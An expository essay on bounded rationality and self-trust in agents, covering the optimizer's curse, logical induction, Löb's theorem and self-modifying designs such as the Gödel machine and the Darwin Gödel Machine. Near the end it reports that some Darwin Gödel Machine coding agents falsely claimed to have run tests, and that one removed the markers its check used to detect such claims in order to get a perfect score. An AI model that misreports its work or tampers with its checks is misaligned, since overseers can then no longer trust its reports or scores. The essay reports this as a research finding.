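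Russell and Subramanian's definition takes into account the time that deliberation takes. Calculative rationality, a weaker standard, requires only that a program would choose perfectly if it ran infinitely fast. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would meet this weaker standard, even though the search would take too long for it ever to make a move. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but have not proved, that simple designs of this kind are a poor starting point for agents that must do well in limited time.

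The designer still has to find the optimal program, which is usually very hard. The designer also has limited time, so the regress has only moved from the agent to the designer. It does less harm there because a designer can often spend months on a rule that an agent will apply in a fraction of a second.

### How much people think before choosing

People seem to settle many questions after very little deliberation. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* whether this could be a sensible use of time. In their model, a person imagines a few possible states of the world, called samples, and chooses whatever would be best in most of them. The chance of imagining any state equals its probability given the evidence. A driver deciding between a bridge and a tunnel might picture one likely pattern of traffic and take the route that would be faster.

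Suppose the evidence makes the bridge 70% likely to be faster. Someone who used all the evidence would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. With one sample, the driver takes the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel 30%, and is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Three samples raise this to 61%.

Vul and colleagues average over choices of every difficulty, treating all probabilities as equally likely. Using the full evidence gives the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 70% for three samples, 67% for one sample and 50% for a blind guess. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the improvement over a blind guess that the full evidence could bring.

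Suppose that each choice takes five seconds to carry out and each sample takes one second. A right choice earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1. With one sample per choice, someone can make 600 choices in an hour and expect to earn $200. With three samples, they make only 450 choices and expect $180, even though they are right more often. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever carrying out a choice takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. More efficient stopping rules, such as continuing until one option leads by a set margin, need about as few samples on average.

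The model also explains why people's guesses in experiments vary so much even though the typical guess is good. When people learn that a cake has already been baking for 45 minutes and predict its total baking time, the typical answer is close to the best prediction from real baking times. But individual answers vary about as much as the real times do, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

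If people adjust their effort sensibly, they should use more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked for this in 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly chose between two options. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the better option, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the stakes (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the samples, and the studies also differed in many other ways.

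Relying on a few samples is a bad idea when a rare outcome would be disastrous. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, someone who imagines a single outcome will overlook the bullet five times out of six. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may deliberately oversample extreme outcomes to avoid this. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops the suggestion and argues that people may be using limited time rationally when extreme events come easily to mind.

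The model also assumes that every sample comes from the correct distribution, but producing even one such sample may take a long chain of deductions, as Vul and colleagues acknowledge. This matters a great deal in mathematics, where the evidence often settles the answer and the difficulty is working out what it implies. Someone who quickly guesses whether a large number is prime can only draw on their current credences, which may be far from what a longer calculation would support.

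### When to trust an expert's intuition

Turing described intuitive judgements as often but not always correct, which leaves open whose judgements to trust, and on what subjects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this problem from opposite sides. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

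- The environment is regular enough to be predictable.
- The expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities, through long practice and feedback.

Kahneman and Klein argue that an expert's intuition can be trusted when the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them from feedback. Chess meets both conditions, because positions contain reliable signs of strength and weakness, and players soon find out whether a move was bad. Picking individual shares meets neither very well, because prices already reflect most of what anyone could notice. Experts can feel equally confident in both cases, so Kahneman and Klein don't accept confidence as evidence of accuracy.

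Mathematical facts never change, but that alone does not meet the first condition, because an expert also needs regularities that are easier to recognise than the answer itself. Number theorists have many of these. For example, small divisors explain most of the ways the primes depart from a random model. The remote digits of π have no known pattern that would let someone guess them faster than computing them, so practice at guessing would presumably teach nothing. For the halting problem, no set of signs can reliably show whether a program halts for every program.

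The time it takes to get feedback varies even more. A student who guesses the answer to an exercise can check it within minutes, and a researcher who guesses that a lemma is true may have a proof or a counterexample within a week. Thousands of such judgements can train an intuition about which lemmas are likely to hold. But a mathematician may wait a lifetime without learning whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Someone who judges that a statement is independent of Peano arithmetic may never get any feedback, because if the problem is hard, they would expect to find no proof whether or not the statement is independent.

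The feedback mathematicians get is also selective. They choose problems they expect to solve, and they publish their successes more often than their failures. An intuition trained on solved problems may therefore be too optimistic about unsolved ones. It may also be unreliable for unnatural statements, such as those Gödel's construction produces, because few mathematicians have practised on them. If so, we have more reason to trust mathematicians' sense of which lemma to try next than their sense of which famous conjectures nobody will ever prove.

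### The highest estimate is usually too high

Even an agent whose estimates are right on average has to be careful when choosing the option with the highest estimate, because that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose two plans are each worth $10, and the agent's estimate of each is independently either $2 too high or $2 too low, with equal probability. The agent picks the plan with the higher estimate. That estimate is $12 unless both are too low, so it is $12 three times out of four and $8 otherwise, for an average of $11. The chosen plan is worth $10, so the agent is disappointed by $1 on average. With ten such plans, there is a more than 99.9% chance that the highest estimate is $12.

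An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is much too high, so picking the highest estimate favours overestimated options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*.

In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an agent that chooses it is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks if one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because of a simulation error they corrected in 2007. When the best option is worth 1 more than the second, and the second is worth 1 more than the third, the agent chooses correctly 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22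 they had published.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice, even though its estimate is too high. The error matters when the agent compares that option with something whose value it knows. In the example with two plans, an agent that believed an estimate of $12 would turn down a guaranteed $11 for a plan worth $10. It might also pay too much for the right to carry out the plan.

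Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior for the true values and then adjust each estimate towards it. Unreliable estimates need the largest adjustment, which can change the ranking. Suppose plans of a certain type are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A hasty estimate of 10 for one plan has an error with standard deviation 3, and a careful estimate of 8 for another has an error with standard deviation 1. If everything is normally distributed, the adjusted values are

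5 + (10 − 5) × 4/(4 + 9) ≈ 6.5 and 5 + (8 − 5) × 4/(4 + 1) = 7.4.

The option with the careful estimate now ranks first. An agent with limited time has reason to expect this problem often, because its estimates usually have the largest errors for the options it has thought about least, so those options are the most likely to look exceptionally good.

The adjustment requires a prior, and the agent may have no good way to choose one. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole group of options. This is reasonable for a large group of similar options, but for a few unusual ones, the spread of the estimates is weak evidence of how much the true values vary. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, which is about choosing between charitable projects, argues that Bayesian remedies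 are often unrealistic, partly for this reason, and that precise probabilities can't represent every kind of uncertainty.

### Learning which estimates to act on

An agent that faces many decisions can instead learn from experience which estimates to trust. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that receives a series of decision problems, each a finite list of options. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

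The agent also has a collection of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A hypothesis outpromises the agent if its promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate: the average of its estimates minus its rewards tends to 0 or below.
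- It covers every hypothesis: if a hypothesis outpromises it infinitely often, the agent must have tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and in those tests the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent could meet the first condition by making very low estimates. The second condition prevents this, because the agent can't keep ignoring a higher promise without evidence against it.

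Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on π. In round t, the agent can take a known amount x or the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The digits appear to be random, so if the agent can't predict them, it should take x when x is above 1/2 and bet on the digit when x is below 1/2. The two conditions lead the agent to do this:

1. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so it can outpromise the agent only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least x.
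2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the tests are unrelated to the digits, they pay 0.5 on average, more than it promised. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually stay at 0.49 or above, and similar hypotheses with promises closer to 1/2 push this limit up to 1/2.
3. The agent's estimates are now at least the larger of x and 1/2, apart from a shortfall that tends to 0. Since it doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high. It can achieve this only by making the right choice in nearly every round.

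More generally, suppose an efficient rule can identify an option in each round and a reward that the option guarantees. The agent's average reward will then eventually be at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. If the options' rewards instead look random to anyone with the agent's computing resources, the same result holds with expected rewards in place of guaranteed ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and can't bid more than its balance. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that keeps bidding 0.9 for rewards of 0.5 therefore runs out of money and can no longer win with high bids, which limits the optimizer's curse. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount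 over time, so a run of bad luck never excludes it permanently. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards 0, which keeps the average overestimation from staying positive.

The theory also covers decisions that depend on a prediction of the agent itself. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. If a deterministic agent knew in advance what each option would pay, it would know its own choice and prefer the other option, a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns from its rewards that choosing the second option pays 0, so it takes the first in nearly every round.

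The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no agent can cover every hypothesis computable within a given time limit and also stay within that limit itself. The theory restricts how long each hypothesis may run but doesn't penalize the agent for time it uses within the limit, so it doesn't show when one more step of thought would be worthwhile. The agent also aims only at the current reward and ignores how its choice will affect later problems.

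All these guarantees concern averages in the limit, so they allow the agent to choose badly for any finite number of rounds, and they don't apply to a decision it faces only once. Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture.

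## Trusting one's own future reasoning without proof

An agent that puts off a question relies on the answer its later self will reach, and one that rewrites its own program or builds a successor relies on the new version's conclusions. In either case, the agent would like to know in advance that the conclusions will be right, but deriving them itself would save no work. If both versions use the same sound formal system, neither will ever prove a falsehood, but the present agent can't prove this within that system.

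### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic. Anyone who believes that T is sound accepts every statement of the form "if T proves P, then P is true", but T does not prove all such statements. When P is 0 = 1, the statement amounts to "T is consistent", which, by Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove.

Halbach (2026) derives the contradiction directly in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*. Suppose T proves all these statements, and let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G".

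1. From the definition of G, T proves that if T proves G, then G is false.
2. By assumption, T also proves that if T proves G, then G is true.
3. Combining these, T proves that T does not prove G.
4. G is equivalent to this conclusion, so T proves G.
5. T can verify that proof, so it proves that T proves G, which contradicts step 3.

One might hope to keep the statements that seem harmless and drop only those about sentences like G and 0 = 1. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out. If □X means that T proves X, then for every sentence P, as Demski and Garrabrant state it,

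□(□P → P) → □P.

T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it already proves P. To see why, suppose T proves that statement, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" cannot cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

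Peano arithmetic could prove Goldbach's conjecture if it could prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". An agent that cannot already prove a statement therefore cannot prove that its later proof of the statement would be reliable.

Löb's theorem can also cause an agent that reasons about its own choices to choose badly. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because a conditional with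 a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

The effects of Löb's theorem can still arise when an agent's resources are limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and processing power.

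### Approving a successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how Löb's theorem affects an agent that may rewrite itself. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a clever program that it does not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action and must supply a proof in T that the action's expected utility (its average value, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it uses the fallback. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

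Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite that leaves the agent with the same design and an equally good fallback. To justify the rewrite, the suggester has to prove that the new version will also do at least as well as its fallback. If the new version uses its fallback, there is nothing to prove. If it does something else, it will have found a proof in T that its action is at least as good. To conclude from this that the action is at least as good, the suggester needs the principle that what T proves is true. The suggester can't check the proof instead, because the new version will find it later, after making observations that the present agent hasn't made.

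Suppose an agent that reasons in a theory T considers replacing itself with a new version, which departs from a fallback policy only when T proves that the alternative action is at least as good. To trust the new version, the agent needs T to prove that any action with such a proof really is at least as good as the fallback. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves that every action open to the new version is at least as good as the fallback. The fallback would then be the worst possible policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Because of it, the agent can't justify even a rewrite that leaves its design unchanged.

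Adding the missing principle would be dangerous, even apart from the formal contradiction. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some point but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it is fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

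Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The argument requires only that the agent trust the next version's reasoning enough, so they suspect that the problem also affects agents that don't demand proofs. An agent that uses standard set theory can't complete the argument, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle prevents the paradox in this case, and any way around it has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

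In one partial solution, each successor uses a weaker system than its predecessor, the reverse of Turing's towers of ever stronger systems. Let T₀ be set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is at T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

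Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each one proves the next consistent, so the agent never runs out of successors it can approve. Each system also proves that any statement of the form "every number passes this test" is true if the next system proves it. If the agent's environment is computable, "at no time does the AI destroy the world" has this form, because a computation can check what has happened up to any given time. The guarantee doesn't cover "the button will eventually be pressed", the conclusion that misled the procrastinating agent, because that statement doesn't have this form. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to apply the method to an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. They still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

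### Approximate knowledge of one's own credences

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an obvious alternative is to use probabilities. Alfred Tarski proved a related limit in the 1930s, showing that no sufficiently expressive language can define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether it is true or false. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can nevertheless describe the probabilities of its own sentences almost exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their objection that the common remedy, treating paradoxical sentences as neither true nor false, also leaves many interesting self-referential sentences undefined.

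Let P(φ) be the agent's credence in a sentence φ, and suppose that φ may itself mention P. The reflection principle, as Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, presents it, is that for every φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the agent's credence in φ is 0.7, for example, the agent is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71. It is also certain of any narrower range with 0.7 strictly inside it, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7. Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to its credence in φ lying between a and b inclusive, then its credence does lie there.

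This small inexactness removes the paradox. Let G be the sentence "your credence in G is less than 30%".

- If the agent's credence in G were above 30%, it would be certain of this fact and hence certain that G is false. Its credence would have to be 0.
- If its credence were below 30%, it would be certain of that too and hence certain that G is true. Its credence would have to be 1.
- If its credence is exactly 30%, it is certain only that the value is extremely close to 30%. It can give a 30% chance to the value being slightly below and a 70% chance to its being 30% or slightly more, so its credence in G is 30%, as required.

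If the agent also had to know its exact credence, the third case would fail. It would be certain that its credence was 30% and not less, so it would be certain that G was false.

The proof that such credences exist uses a fixed-point theorem:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments of credences that give probability 1 to the axioms of some consistent theory. A mixture of two such assignments is another one, and the set is closed and compact, which roughly means that sequences of assignments cannot escape from it in the limit.
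2. For each assignment P, write down every statement of the form "the credence in φ lies strictly between a and b" that is true of P. Together these describe P.
3. Match P with all the assignments that are certain of this description. There are always some, because one can interpret the symbol for credences as referring to P. But they may differ from P, since being certain of the description can change the credences in sentences that mention credences.
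4. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some assignment is among its own matches. It is certain of a correct description of itself, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

An agent can't make much use of the result. The proof doesn't show how to find the assignment, and no program can compute coherent credences for arithmetic. The assignment satisfies the reflection principle for each sentence, but it can't give probability 1 to the statement that it does so for every sentence, because that would lead to a contradiction. Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle remained unsolved, and that a solution would require a computable version and a worked example of an agent modifying itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox later appeared in this system in almost the same form as in systems based on proof.

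The principle also doesn't ensure good decisions. One reader of Yudkowsky's post considered an agent choosing between two options. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, where G is now the statement "your credence in G is less than 10%". Option B always pays 5. The agent's credence in G must be 10%, so option A seems worth 9. But the principle apparently allows the agent to be certain that it will choose B while believing that if it did choose A, G would probably be true. The agent would then value A at less than 5 and choose B, as it expected. The principle puts no useful limits on beliefs about what would follow from an action that the agent is sure it won't take. As in the $5 and $10 problem, a mistaken belief about an option stops the agent from ever trying it.

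### What a logical inductor expects of its later self

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give an algorithm that learns to describe its own credences. The algorithm is a logical inductor, which means it revises its credences every day and no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can exploit them for unlimited profit. Suppose for each n there is a sentence equivalent to "on day n, the inductor's credence in this sentence is below 80%". The inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to 80% as n grows. If it stayed noticeably below 80%, the sentences would be true and bettors could profit by buying bets on them at the low price. If it stayed noticeably above 80%, the sentences would be false and bettors could profit by selling those bets.

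A logical inductor also acquires a limited kind of trust in the formal system it learns from. Suppose it learns from Peano arithmetic, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor's credence on day n that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols tends to 1. It can learn to trust set theory, a stronger system, in the same sense. But its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which places no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If an efficient program lists a series of inconsistent systems, the inductor learns to distrust them no matter how long their contradictions take to find. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, an agent that trusted every system until it found a contradiction might trust an inconsistent one for a very long time.

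Two theorems concern its later credences. Let Pₙ(φ) be the credence in φ on day n, let f(n) be a later day, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that an efficient program can list. Let Eₙ be the value the inductor expects a quantity to have on day n. By the first theorem, the difference between

Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

tends to 0. The inductor's present credence therefore comes to match the average of the credences it expects to have later. If it thinks it is equally likely to end up with a credence of 70% or 10%, its credence now should be about 40%.

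The second theorem, called self-trust, covers what the inductor would believe now if it learned that it would later be confident. For probabilities pₙ that the inductor's credences determine by an efficient rule,

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. I is 0 if the later credence is at most pₙ and rises continuously to 1 over a narrow range above pₙ. The sign ≳ means that the left side may be smaller, but only by an amount that tends to 0. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives the rough meaning:

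credence now in φ, given that the later credence in φ exceeds p, is at least about p.

For example, the inductor may now think that φ is unlikely. If it learned only that it would later be more than 95% confident in φ, its credence would rise to at least about 95%. It treats its later confidence as evidence that φ is true, even without knowing what calculation will produce that confidence.

The function I has to rise gradually, because the theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff. Let φ be the sentence "my credence in φ on the later day will be below 50%". If the later credence is 50% or more, φ is false. The inductor can work this out today, so its credence in φ, given that the later credence is 50% or more, should be close to 0, not 50%. With a gradual rise, it effectively learns only that the later credence is very near 50%, and then its credence in φ is about 50%. The inductor can therefore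 trust its later self in general and still recognise a paradox that its later self will get wrong.

A later self with accurate credences may still act badly. The theorem is about beliefs, not goals or choices, and Garrabrant and colleagues state that a logical inductor is "not a decision-making algorithm". It doesn't choose which question to think about or whether to press a button. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the procrastination paradox. An agent that relies on it to put off a task until tomorrow still needs a separate reason to think it will do the task then.

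The theorem also applies only to later credences of the same inductor. An agent that replaces its algorithm needs other grounds for trusting the new one. The guarantee holds in the limit, with poor bounds on how soon it takes effect, so it doesn't show that the inductor's trust in its later self is well placed on any particular day.

Later work has tried to extend such results from beliefs to actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent would preserve them in its later versions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But avoiding the obstacle does not guarantee that such an agent would preserve its properties, and Armstrong did not show that it would. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise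 expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

### A machine that demands proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change is better than continuing without it. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, it is an agent that has a suggester and whose fallback is to remain an agent of the same kind.

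If the new version uses the same formal system, the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle because it can't prove that this system is consistent. It can still approve a version that uses a weaker system, but each such rewrite would reduce what it can prove.

The machine also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged, because it can't rule out that its own formal system is inconsistent. With an inconsistent system, it could accept any proposal, and might by luck accept the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their method of justifying rewrites does not carry over to Gödel machines.

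Proof is still useful for checking rewrites despite these results. An agent can prove that a new sorting routine always returns a sorted list without assuming anything about what its successor will prove. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply proofs with their modifications, and argues that progress in program verification and language models has made this more practical. The proofs would establish only those properties of the system that somebody has chosen and written down, which is a more modest goal than proving that each change is the best use of the system's time.

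### Machines that test their changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests its changes instead of proving them useful. It keeps an archive of coding agents that run on fixed language models. In each round it picks agents from the archive, has them edit their own code, and runs the edited versions on programming tasks. A version that still works joins the archive even if it scores lower than its predecessor, because later improvements may build on it. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and in a separate experiment from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

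Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because nobody has to prove that the new version reasons correctly. But a better score is evidence of better work only if the test measures the right thing. Some of the agents falsely claimed to have run tests, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to correct this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the check used to detect false claims. Even without such tampering, the best of many scores is likely to be somewhat too high because of the optimizer's curse.

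Other designs limit how often a change is accepted by chance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) explains that ordinary statistical guarantees do not apply directly to an agent that changes itself, because they usually assume that the data and the evaluation method are independent of the program under test, and such an agent helps to produce both. The paper's design therefore keeps the underlying model fixed and allows changes only to a small add-on that steers the model and to the software around it. Each change must pass a statistical test against a fixed error budget, and the test produces a certificate that people can audit.

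"Anytime-valid" means that the error bound holds no matter when the tester decides to stop. One way to achieve this is with imaginary bets. The tester gives the old and new versions the same random task, ignores ties, and bets at even odds that the new version does better. The tester starts with $1 and stakes half of the current sum each time. If the new version is no better, these bets are fair or worse, so by a theorem of Jean Ville the chance that the sum ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. The tester can check the sum after every task and accept the change as soon as it reaches $40, which can happen after as few as ten straight wins.

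When an agent proposes many changes, the protection depends on how the tester divides the allowed chance of error among them. If each of 100 useless changes has a 5% chance of passing, five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. If each test uses fresh tasks, the tester can keep the total chance of error below 5%, however many changes the agent proposes, by allowing 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. But later changes become harder to accept. For the tenth, the imaginary sum has to reach $20,480, which takes at least 25 wins in a row.

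Such a budget covers only the claim being tested, here that the new version does better than the old one on the kind of tasks sampled. It doesn't cover other kinds of tasks, or a rare disaster that didn't occur during the test. The exact claim matters even more when changes accumulate. If a test establishes only that a change loses no more than 1% of performance, an agent could correctly pass it 100 times in a row and still lose about 63% of its original performance.
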